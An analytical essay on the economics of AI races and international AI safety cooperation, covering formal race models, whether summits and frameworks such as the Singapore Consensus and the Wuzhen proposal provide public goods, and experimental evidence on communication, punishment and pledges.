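The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and some maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c − s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

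If all the teams in an AI race are equally capable, the least careful one wins, and everyone gets the minimum level of safety. The race is safer when skill matters more (a higher *μ*), because teams then gain less by cutting corners. Less enmity between teams also makes the race safer, and having fewer teams usually does too.

The most surprising result concerns information. Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases, and their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

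| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, *μ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know how capable it or its rivals are has no particular reason to cut safety. A team that knows it is weak will cut safety because that is its best chance of winning. When every team's capability is public, the leader is under less pressure to cut safety if it is far ahead, but will do so if a rival is close behind.

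Ignorance is safest in both rows, but when enmity is low and skill counts for little, as in the second row, teams that know about each other can be safer than teams that know only about themselves. Armstrong and colleagues therefore oversimplify when they write in their abstract that the more teams know about their capabilities, the greater the danger. The comparison between the last two columns is the relevant one for governments, because real developers know a good deal about their own work.

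The number of teams can also affect the risk. In the first row, going from two teams to five raises the risk in the no-information case from 0% to 60%. But when each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the risk if skill matters enough, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to come first.

### When it is safer to know less about a rival

The model by Armstrong and colleagues assumes that the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption for a race between two states. If *k*<sub>i</sub> is a state's capability minus its spending on safety, its chance of winning is

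$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{m k_i}}{e^{m k_i} + e^{m k_j}}$$

The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. When *m* is 0, each state is equally likely to win. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 62% of the time if *m* is 5, 73% if it is 10, and over 99% if it is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises a state's chance of winning by more.

When capabilities are public in this model, states that turn out to be far apart in capability compete less, because the laggard can't catch up by cutting corners and the leader doesn't need to cut them to stay ahead. But states that turn out to be close cut safety drastically. Which effect is larger depends on *m*. In the model's main illustration, with high enmity, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above it.

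Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 it had more than a thousand. The researchers think that credible disclosure of the Soviet numbers might have prevented this build-up. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, showed publicly that the two countries were close in space technology, and it started a race. These cases fit the model, but the researchers chose them to illustrate it, and national prestige alone would explain much of the space race.

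Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a race becomes more decisive as researchers become more certain about what leads to progress and expect it to come quickly. They wrote when many experts thought human-level AI was decades away, and progress since then has been much faster. By their reasoning, this moves AI towards the range where it is dangerous to tell close rivals how close they are.

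They also consider a race in which the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too, because both states run risky tests along the way. Overall safety is then a weighted sum of the two states' efforts:

$$\text{safety} = \gamma s_{\text{winner}} + (1-\gamma) s_{\text{loser}}$$

As the loser's share grows, both states invest less in safety because each keeps less of the benefit of its own care. Sandler gave a similar explanation for why countries have cut sulphur emissions much more than nitrogen oxides, arguing that each country keeps more of the benefit when it cuts its own sulphur.

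These models leave out agreements between the racers. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield discussed such agreements in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), without building a formal model. They argued that developers are more likely to cooperate on safety if they trust each other, expect to gain from mutual cooperation and expect to lose a lot if nobody cooperates. It also helps if a developer would lose little by cooperating with a rival that cheats, and gain little by cheating on one that cooperates. Governments can influence some of these conditions, for instance by fining developers that cheat, but they have less control over how much the winner of a race gains.

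### Models from 2025 and 2026

Newer models differ on whether a race is inevitable, largely because they make different assumptions about what the racers care about. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, each power's payoff is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, and doesn't include the risk of losing control of AI. Any power that pauses falls behind, so both reduce alignment work to the minimum. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also has two players choosing between a race and a moratorium, but concludes that self-interest could lead countries to the moratorium.

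Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show how both answers can be right. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 to a top speed of 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. The result depends on how the disaster risk, expressed as a single rate, compares with two cutoffs:

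$$(1-g)(\alpha-\beta) \quad \text{and} \quad (1-g)\alpha$$

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the risk is below 0.5, the firms race and can't sustain pacing, which means moving only as fast as safety does. If the risk is above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing isn't. Between the cutoffs, both are equilibria and both firms prefer pacing, but a firm that slows down alone just loses its lead. Talks have the best chance of changing the outcome in this middle range because the firms face a coordination problem there. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, so a best-shot discovery could make restraint easier to sustain and systems safer.

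The model has only two firms, identical except for any head start. Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United States and China. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a similar race between two identical players, acknowledges that the real race may also include companies and smaller states.

Market conditions also affect the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may release systems too early because they want the advantage of being first, but may also free ride by waiting for their rivals to discover what goes wrong.

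### What rivals should tell each other

Information about whether a rival is keeping its commitments can have a very different effect from information about how capable it is. The older models cover only capability, so while they might be a reason for forums to spread less information about that, they are not a reason to spread less about compliance.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that can each permanently stop development. When the risk is high enough, each would stop if the other did. If each immediately sees what the other does, they stop at a definite point. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain, because a firm that stopped would fall far behind before its rival noticed and followed.

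A related problem is that firms can hide their progress. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm can develop a model internally for a period *L* before anyone else sees it. A firm that secretly races during that time gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. With *g* = 0.5 and a six-month delay, the lead equals three months of full-speed work. If the risk of disaster is moderate, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay by placing outside evaluators inside companies.

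Even this kind of transparency can backfire. If a firm isn't sure that its rival is rational, faster detection reduces what the firm loses by waiting for the rival to stop first. According to Fudenberg and Koh, at intermediate levels of trust a modest improvement in monitoring can therefore destroy an equilibrium in which both firms stop early, and a larger improvement can restore it.

Warnings about dangers are harder to classify, because they can also reveal progress. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and it started a project to help defenders fix them. Competitors also learned from the announcement what the model could do. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses this case to introduce a model in which a laboratory finds evidence of a danger and decides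 whether to publish it. In the model, a warning lets defenders prepare, but a rival may conclude that it is falling behind and speed up, because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects. Laboratories with a valuable lead have more to lose from this, so they withhold warnings more often.

In Ding's numerical example, 18% of advanced laboratories with evidence of a danger publish it, compared with 28% of the others, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. The warnings still reduce the risk of an accident slightly. If a government pays laboratories more to report, they report more often, but the rival then speeds up after every warning and the risk rises. Modest rewards reduce the risk most, and in some cases it is best to offer no reward.

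Ding adds a confidential channel that reaches defenders but not the rival, and assumes that it protects somewhat fewer people than a public warning would. Some of the advanced laboratories switch to it, the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk becomes more than six times as large. The figures are illustrative, and Ding notes that no one can tell from public records whether Anthropic's announcement changed any competitor's schedule. A forum could let developers report dangers to a trusted body, which would pass the details to the people able to fix them without telling rival developers who found them.

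## Does hosting a meeting or agreeing a framework count as providing a public good?

A forum that passed confidential warnings to people able to act on them would make everyone a little safer. Most AI forums produce speeches and documents instead, and their supporters often call these public goods too. In November 2026, the World Internet Conference, held every year in Wuzhen, China, released several reports, including one on frontier AI safety and a guide to e-commerce for developing economies. According to *2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会成果丰硕* (Xia, 2026), these reports further expanded the supply of public goods.

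A report that anyone can download meets the economic definition of a public good, even if nobody reads it. But people in every country need a low risk of harm from AI, and hosting a meeting contributes to that only if it makes the risk lower than it would otherwise have been.

### The parts of a forum

A forum produces several things, and they are different kinds of goods.

| Part of a forum | Who can have it | Kind of good |
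|---|---|---|
| A seat in the room | People the host invites, until the room is full | Private good |
| What people say behind closed doors | The people in the room and anyone they tell | Club good |
| The published text | Anyone with internet access | Public good |
| Lower AI risk, if anyone acts more safely as a result | Everyone | Public good |
| Prestige and influence | Mainly the host | Private benefit |

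About 1,800 guests from 138 countries and regions attended the 2026 Wuzhen summit, but ministers from fewer than 20 countries attended its ministerial meeting, according to Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released* (2026). A livestream can let any number of people watch, though they usually can't ask questions or change the draft. The number of countries attending therefore doesn't show how many had a say.

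Blomquist and colleagues list dialogue platforms, peacekeeping forces and early warning systems among the tools for supplying world peace. By the same reasoning, an AI summit is a tool for supplying safety. A framework can be both a tool and a public good, because any country can copy the text, but copying it doesn't automatically make anyone safer.

### Joint products

Hosts usually get something for themselves. The 2026 Wuzhen summit included a trade fair with 671 companies and institutions, and awards for companies such as Baidu, Tencent and IBM. A government that hosts a summit can also choose the agenda and present itself as a leader. Critics sometimes conclude that such events are only public relations.

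Some activities produce private and public benefits at once, which economists call joint products. A landowner who plants a forest can sell the timber, while everyone benefits because the trees absorb carbon. Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler showed in 1984 that joint products can change how much people free ride, because someone who wants the private benefit has to produce the public one too.

Suppose that a summit costs its host 10 and lowers AI risk by an amount worth 4 to each of 20 countries, including the host. The total benefit is 80, but no country would pay 10 to get 4. If hosting also brings prestige worth 7, the host gains 11 in total and holds the summit. The prestige solves the free-rider problem by giving the host a reason to pay for a benefit that the other 19 countries get for free.

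Now suppose the prestige is worth 11 and the summit doesn't lower risk. The government still hosts it, so a government's eagerness to host doesn't show that anyone else will benefit.

Prestige can also distort what the host provides. Suppose the host could spend leftover money on either a signing ceremony that adds 2 to its own prestige or follow-up work that makes the summit worth 1 more to each of the 20 countries. The follow-up work is worth 20 in total, but the host gets only 1 of that, so it chooses the ceremony.

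### The case for hosting, in four premises

A government that claims to provide a public good by hosting a forum needs four things to be true:

1. The forum's output is open to everyone.
2. The output would not exist without the forum.
3. Other people use it, or change what they do because of it.
4. That change lowers the risk from AI.

If all four premises are true, the host has contributed to a global public good, whatever its motives. But it is easy to overestimate how likely that is. Someone who is 80% confident of each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true, should be only about 41% confident that all four are true (0.8<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.41).

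**Is it open to everyone?** Often only the participants get the most valuable part of a meeting. Officials find out what their rivals worry about, and a few people settle the wording before anyone else sees it. But a closed meeting can still provide a public good if everyone can benefit from its results. If two governments agree in private to protect model weights better, people in other countries are safer even if they never hear about it. Publication is still useful, because outsiders can't hold a government to a promise they don't know about.

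Some of what a forum produces might have existed without it. Scientists from different countries write papers together without help from ministers, and a government may wait for a summit to announce a policy it has already decided on. The forum then gets credit for something it didn't cause. It also takes up time that officials and experts could have spent on other work, so it adds less than a list of its outputs suggests.

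On the other hand, a scheduled meeting can get work finished, because ministers want something to announce. Researchers from rival countries may also find it easier to attend if a government has invited them. The best evidence of whether a forum made a difference would come from what participants were doing before it met. If a company had already published its safety policy six months before presenting it at the forum, the forum probably deserves little credit for it.

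**Does anyone use the text?** Governments often sign texts that ask them to do what they already do or intend, so they comply, but not because of the text. A sceptic can reasonably ask for an example of someone who acted differently because of one. Such examples should be possible to find, because a regulator may copy a definition into a law, or a research funder may build a programme around a list of priorities. Influence on how officials think is harder to trace, and a forum may have some effects that nobody can document.

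A forum can change what developers do without lowering risk. If it persuaded every developer to report its score on one of the safety benchmarks that mostly measure general capability, for example, nobody would be safer. A summit could even increase risk by reassuring voters and so weakening the pressure for regulation.

Nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe directly, so this premise will always rest partly on judgement. But some changes are clearly connected to a particular harm. Better security makes it harder to steal a dangerous model, and faster software repairs leave attackers less time. A forum's supporters should be able to name the harm they expect it to prevent and explain how.

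### How talk can change what states do

Much of what happens at a forum is what game theorists call cheap talk, meaning messages that senders lose nothing by sending and that nobody can enforce. Such messages could influence governments in at least three ways, even when billions of dollars are at stake.

In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane tried to explain why international cooperation continued after the United States lost some of its postwar economic dominance. He argued that states often want to make agreements, but bargaining takes time and effort, and they don't know enough about one another. International institutions reduce both problems. Without a forum, ten states that each negotiate with all the others need 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 separate negotiations. In a forum they can all work on the same text, and the staff, procedures and personal contacts are still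 there when the next problem comes up. This helps only if there is an agreement the states would want, since the institutions Keohane describes mostly don't force states to do anything.

Sometimes there are many acceptable agreements and the parties have to pick the same one. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate. Many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, which people choose because they expect others to choose it.

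Safety rules for AI need focal points too. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, while a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models above 10<sup>26</sup>. AI doesn't suddenly become dangerous at either number. If governments wanted a common threshold, a forum could help just by putting one number in a text that everyone has seen.

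Michael Chwe's *Rational Ritual* (2001) explains why it matters that people know what others have seen. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose ten companies would each delay a dangerous type of model if the other nine did. A regulator could email the plan to each of them, but none would know whether the others had read it. If the regulator announces the plan with all ten in the room, each company hears it and sees the others hear it. Chwe argues that public ceremonies often create common knowledge in this way, so the staged part of a summit may be useful. But a ceremony does this only among people who are paying attention, and a company that stays away may not know or care what the others heard.

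### When talk is enough

Suppose that two states, A and B, each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

This is a stag hunt, a coordination problem named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag if they work together, but any of them may leave to catch a hare. Both states like mutual restraint best, so each will hold back if it expects the other to do the same. But if each expects the other to race, both will race.

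If *p* is the probability that B restrains, A does at least as well by restraining when

$$9p \geq 8p + 7(1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad p \geq \tfrac{7}{8}$$

A state that is 80% sure its rival will hold back will still race, because being wrong would do it so much harm. A forum could make a large difference here without enforcing anything, by raising each state's confidence from 80% to 90%.

In the next table, the payoff from racing while the other state restrains is 10 instead of 8. Nothing else is different.

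| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 9, 9 | 0, 10 |
| **A races** | 10, 0 | 7, 7 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, the two-player version of the cooperation problem that the four states faced with their common project. Whatever B does, A does better by racing, so A would race even if it fully trusted B's promise. The two states could promise restraint at a summit, and both would still have a reason to race the next day.

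Something has to change the payoffs. If a state that races while the other restrains loses 2, perhaps because other countries restrict trade with it, its payoff falls from 10 to 8. The second table is then the same as the first, and talk can help again.

Evidence could have the same effect. A government may value winning the race at 10 because it assumes it would control the AI it built. If scientists convinced it that it might lose control, it could lower its estimate to 8. This is one way a scientific assessment such as the International AI Safety Report might influence a race without containing any obligations. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two AI firms, whether the firms face a coordination problem depends on how high the risk of disaster is.

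The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that talk may fail even in a stag hunt. His example used the payoffs in the first table. Suppose B doesn't trust A and has decided to race. B still wants A to restrain, because B then gets 8 instead of 7. So B will promise restraint whatever it intends, and A learns nothing from the promise.

This objection is more serious for AI than for Rousseau's hunters. A state that has decided to race gains if its rival slows down, so it has a reason to lie. A hunter who has decided to catch a hare has no such reason, because the other hunter's choice doesn't affect the catch.

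Still, if B expects A to believe the promise, B does better by keeping it, since it gets 9 instead of 8. The promise can therefore be self-fulfilling if both sides expect it to work, and players in laboratory experiments have often coordinated better after talking. A forum can also ask states to let inspectors into their data centres. A state that agreed would give up little if it planned to restrain and a lot if it planned to race, so B's offer to admit inspectors could give A some evidence of B's plans.

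### Standards and pledges

Shared frameworks have the same strengths and weaknesses as talk. Some parts of a framework help the parties coordinate, but following others would go against their interests.

A common format for incident reports is an example of the first kind. Each country that adopts it makes it more useful to the countries already using it, because they can read and compare more reports. Agreeing on a format can still be difficult, since each country would prefer one that its own companies already use. But once most countries use the same format, a country gains little by using a different one and mainly makes things harder for itself.

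A pledge to stop training a powerful model until it passes certain tests takes money and time to keep, and a developer that keeps it loses the most when rivals ignore it. More signatures don't remove the temptation to break the pledge, and may increase it, because a developer gains more by continuing to train when everyone else has stopped. Such a pledge needs a way to check who is keeping it and a penalty for breaking it.

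A single document can contain both a standard and a pledge. For example, it might set out a standard test for whether a model can explain how to make biological weapons, which lets governments compare results, and also include a pledge not to release models that fail. Finishing the standard is useful, but it doesn't mean that anyone will keep the pledge.

At Wuzhen, Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, said that standards bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) should produce technical norms, while forums like Wuzhen bring different groups together and build consensus (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *让AI走向开放，让治理跟上发展*). Arnaud Taddei, who chairs an ITU group on security standards, hoped that Wuzhen would do more to coordinate standards. Coordinating standards would give the forum a product that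 others could use and that is easier to assess than consensus.

### The Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025, Singapore brought together more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries to agree on priorities for technical AI safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sorts the research into three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that people can trust, and controlling systems after deployment. Contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and researchers from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They took part as individuals, so their employers made no commitments.

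The text is free to read, which satisfies the first premise. It is less clear how much of it would have existed anyway. An eight-person committee wrote the first draft, using the International AI Safety Report and research agendas that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the British government's AI safety institute and others had published. Most of the ideas were therefore available before the meeting. The meeting added a single list that American and Chinese scientists had discussed and revised together. This is of some use as common knowledge, because a Chinese researcher who wants to work on one of these problems can cite the list to show that American colleagues also consider that problem important.

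Song and colleagues looked for "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that developers would benefit from sharing. Their examples include risk thresholds, methods for evaluating risks and some ways to verify claims. This was a sensible choice for a meeting with no enforcement power, because rivals lose little by cooperating on these subjects. But it left out the hardest problem, which is how to get developers to do things that would put them behind their competitors. The Consensus says that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient.

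A second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, produced an updated version. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds a fourth area, making society more resilient to AI failures and misuse, and gives more specific priorities for problems such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The added detail should make it more useful to funders, since the first list covered so much of the field that it gave little guidance on what to leave out. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

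The updated version also contains some evidence against relying on published research. It says investment in AI capabilities still outpaces safety efforts, and developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. It describes the science on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse as comparatively mature, and says the main obstacles are standardisation, adoption and safeguards that people can easily remove. Another list of research priorities won't make a company adopt a method it already knows about. The document acknowledges this and calls for stronger incentives and accountability.

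Singapore has provided a modest public good, a common research agenda that anyone can use. It is uncertain whether the agenda has made AI safer. It would be good evidence for the third premise if a research funder started a programme because of the agenda, and evidence for the fourth if a developer adopted a method from that programme. Singapore probably also gains a reputation as a place where both Americans and Chinese are willing to meet, which gives it a reason to keep paying for the meetings.

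### The World Internet Conference's framework

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes a global system for AI safety with the United Nations at its centre. The United Nations didn't write it, and no group of governments has agreed to it. The paper appeared on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, in November 2026, when it was already a year old. Its cover is dated November 2025, and China Daily (2025) reported its release at that year's Wuzhen summit on 8 November.

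The World Internet Conference began as an annual event in 2014 and became an international organisation with headquarters in Beijing in 2022. Its founders were the mobile phone industry association GSMA, the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent, a Chinese laboratory, and the Chinese bodies that manage the country's internet addresses and respond to cyberattacks. It had 140 members from around 30 countries, including companies and individuals, according to its *About Us* (2024). In November 2025 China Daily identified its chair, Zhuang Rongwen, as director of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. *China's World Internet Conference goes 'international'* (Li) described the new organisation as part of Beijing's efforts to promote its vision of global cyberspace.

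The paper doesn't name a funder. The organisation that issued it has close ties to the Chinese state, but those ties don't make the paper official Chinese policy. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and both had contributed to the Singapore Consensus. Contributors also came from universities in Britain, Germany, Brazil and Russia, and from an Arab intergovernmental organisation, but the writing group came entirely from institutions in China. More than 30 experts discussed a draft at a seminar in September 2025, as China Daily reported at the time.

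The paper recommends a network for monitoring advanced AI, regular international tests, and a shared collection of testing tools. Experts would discuss routine risks, while ministers or heads of government would handle the most serious ones. In an emergency, countries would act together to suspend dangerous research or cut off its funding. A platform with a mandate from the UN General Assembly would coordinate all this, and international conventions could gradually make some of the duties binding.

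The shared tests and tools are mostly coordination problems, and a well-written proposal could help with them. The emergency powers are a cooperation problem, because a government whose developers were about to win a race would have a strong reason to refuse to suspend their work. The paper notes that current agreements lack verification and that breaking them has few consequences. One of its remedies is to assess each country's compliance and link the result to its international reputation. In the prisoner's dilemma above, that would work if a damaged reputation reduced a state's payoff by more than 1, the amount it gains by racing alone. The temptation to race may be much larger for a technology that governments consider decisive for their economies and armies. The paper doesn't explain why the leading AI powers would accept a body that could stop them.

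The paper also reflects its host's interests in places. It criticises export controls and "technological blockades", a complaint China often makes about American restrictions on chips, and it offers China's rules for labelling AI-generated content as a reference for other countries. These positions may be reasonable, but a forum's host can influence what its text presents as common ground. The paper also understates private AI investment in 2024 by a factor of ten. It gives about $10.9 billion for the United States and $930 million for China, but the Stanford report it cites gives $109.1 billion and $9.3 billion.

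Anyone can read and use the proposal, so it satisfies the first premise. Its survey of existing AI rules and its comparisons with nuclear safety, aviation and public health could save other people some work, though many of the institutions it uses as models were already familiar from earlier proposals. The evidence for the third premise is weak. The paper is meant as a reference for others, and China Daily's announcement reports praise from experts but doesn't mention any government or company that agreed to act on it.

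The organisation released a separate report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2026), at the 2026 summit. Zeng told the summit that it maps the risks of frontier AI, reviews current practice, identifies gaps and recommends closer coordination, according to People's Daily's *开源开放 共建共享* (2026). A second report gives readers more recent information, but only a government or company acting on the recommendations would show that the series is reducing risk.

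## When do talks and pledges between states change what they do?

Researchers can't observe what governments would have done without a summit, so they compare laboratory groups that can talk with groups that can't, and treaties that gave states different reasons to comply. Both comparisons suggest that talks work best when each party already wants to do its part if the others do theirs, and that a good treaty can sometimes create that situation.

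### Talking and punishing in the laboratory

Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Communication and Free-Riding Behavior*, had small groups of students play several rounds of a public goods game, much like the one the four states face with their common project. Without communication, contributions fell towards zero over the rounds. When the players could talk, they contributed significantly more, although nothing they said was binding.

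Many experiments have found that people cooperate more when they can communicate. Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, reviewed 35 years of experiments with prisoner's dilemmas and found that a model of pure self-interest usually mispredicted what people did, most of all on the effect of language. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 results and found that communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, the average group that talked cooperated more than about 84% of the groups that didn't. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and only 0.46 for written messages, and it was stronger in larger groups.

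The content of the messages matters too. In *Communication and punishment in voluntary contribution experiments* (2006), Bochet, Page and Putterman compared three ways of communicating. Face-to-face talk had a very strong effect on contributions, and an anonymous chat room worked almost as well. Letting players send one another only numbers through a computer had no net effect. A table of national pledges is more like these numerical messages than like a conversation.

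*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes an experiment in which groups had to invest enough to avoid a shared loss. Communication led to better outcomes, though it didn't sway committed free riders. It helped because the more cooperative players kept investing even when their group had fallen behind.

Punishment does change how free riders behave. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) put 112 students into groups of four. Each student received 20 tokens per round, and each token contributed returned 0.4 to every member, the same return as in the four-state example. Each group played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it, in varying order. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what the others had contributed and could pay to reduce one another's earnings. Cutting someone's earnings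 for the round by 10% cost 1 token, and cutting them by 30% cost 4. Students earned an average of $34 in sessions of about two hours.

| Average contribution in the last round, out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group each round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Players who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average lost about 68% of their earnings to punishment. Before punishment, someone who kept all 20 tokens while the other three players contributed everything would earn 44, compared with 32 for contributing. A 68% cut would leave the free rider with about 14. The threat of punishment therefore made contributing the better choice even for selfish players.

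Selfish players would never carry out a threat to punish free riders, because punishing costs them money and everyone else shares the benefit. Fehr and Gächter found that people punished free riders anyway, even in groups they would probably never meet again, and attributed this to anger. Governments sometimes act in anger too, but a trade sanction costs exporters money and needs the approval of several ministries. Each country would also prefer that another country impose it.

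Irwin's *Implications for climate-change policy of research on cooperation in social dilemmas*, a background paper for the World Bank, recommends, among other things, letting cooperators punish defectors without withdrawing their own cooperation. Otherwise, a cooperator can respond to a free rider only by contributing less, which also hurts the other cooperators.

### When everyone fears the same disaster

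In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced a game that more closely resembles catastrophic risk. Six students each received €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account in each of ten rounds. If the account reached €120, they kept whatever money they had left. If it didn't, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing it all, depending on the version. Ten groups played each version.

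A student who paid a fair share of €20 in a successful group kept €20. If everyone paid nothing, each could expect to keep €4 in the 90% version, €20 in the 50% version and €36 in the 10% version. Success was clearly worthwhile only in the 90% version, where five of the ten groups reached the target and the other five narrowly missed it. One group succeeded in the 50% version and none in the 10% version. A serious shared risk made people contribute, but without any discussion their contributions often fell short of the target.

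Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, added pledges and varied how much the players knew about the danger. The 400 students played in groups of ten. Each could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten more at €1, and every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each player in the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Before contributing, each player proposed a group target and pledged an amount, knowing that neither was binding.

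In other versions, after the players had contributed, a spinning wheel determined the loss (between €10 and €20), the threshold (between 100 and 200 chips), or both.

| What was uncertain | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total contributed | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
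| Threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When players knew the threshold, 98% contributed at least as much as they had pledged. About four in five contributed less than their pledge when the threshold was uncertain, even though these groups had proposed higher targets and pledged more. Uncertainty about the severity of the disaster made no significant difference.

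The payoffs explain this. Suppose the threshold is 150 chips and the other nine players contribute 135 between them. The tenth player can contribute the last 15 for €6 and avoid losing €15. This is a coordination problem, and pledges help the players reach the outcome they all prefer.

If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip within that range lowers the probability of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to each player, on top of the usual €0.05. An expensive chip brings its buyer €0.20 and the whole group €2, but costs the buyer €1. Buying it would benefit the group, but no self-interested player will do so, which makes this a cooperation problem.

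By the same arithmetic, an expensive chip is worth its price to the buyer only if the range of possible thresholds, *w*, is narrow enough:

$$\frac{15}{w} + 0.05 \geq 1, \quad \text{or} \quad w \leq 15.8 \text{ chips}$$

Research that narrowed the range from 100 chips to 50 wouldn't change anyone's incentives, but narrowing it to 15 would. Barrett and Dannenberg reported in 2014 that players behaved very differently on either side of such a dividing line.

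This also helps to explain why exchanging numbers worked here but not in Bochet and colleagues' experiment. Their players had a reason to free ride whatever the others announced. Here the threshold was known, so a player who believed the others' pledges had a good reason to keep their own pledge.

Two groups still failed when the threshold was known, in each case because a single player contributed far less than promised.

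The AI case looks more like the game with an unknown threshold. Experts disagree about which capabilities would be dangerous, how much computing power would produce them and whether a sharp threshold exists. If these results carry over, a scientific report might change governments' behaviour more by showing fairly precisely where the danger begins than by convincing them that an AI catastrophe would be terrible.

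### Pledge and review

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country sets its own climate target, and the others review its progress. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, tested this approach with 195 students in groups of five. Each student had five chips worth €0.10 each and fifteen worth €1 each. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, each student was sure to lose €20, and the probability of the loss fell steadily to zero as contributions rose from 50 to 100. Each student would end with €24 if everyone contributed everything and €14.50 if nobody contributed.

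The players chose a target, made pledges and then contributed in two stages. In three of the four versions, they also graded one another before contributing, between the two stages or at the end. They used the German school scale, from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient).

Groups that expected grades generally set higher targets and made higher pledges, but their contributions rose less. Only the groups that gave grades at the end contributed noticeably more, by 19% on average, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The average probability of disaster in those groups was 62%, compared with 84% in the groups without grades. Because the grades came after the last contribution, any effect must have come from players anticipating them.

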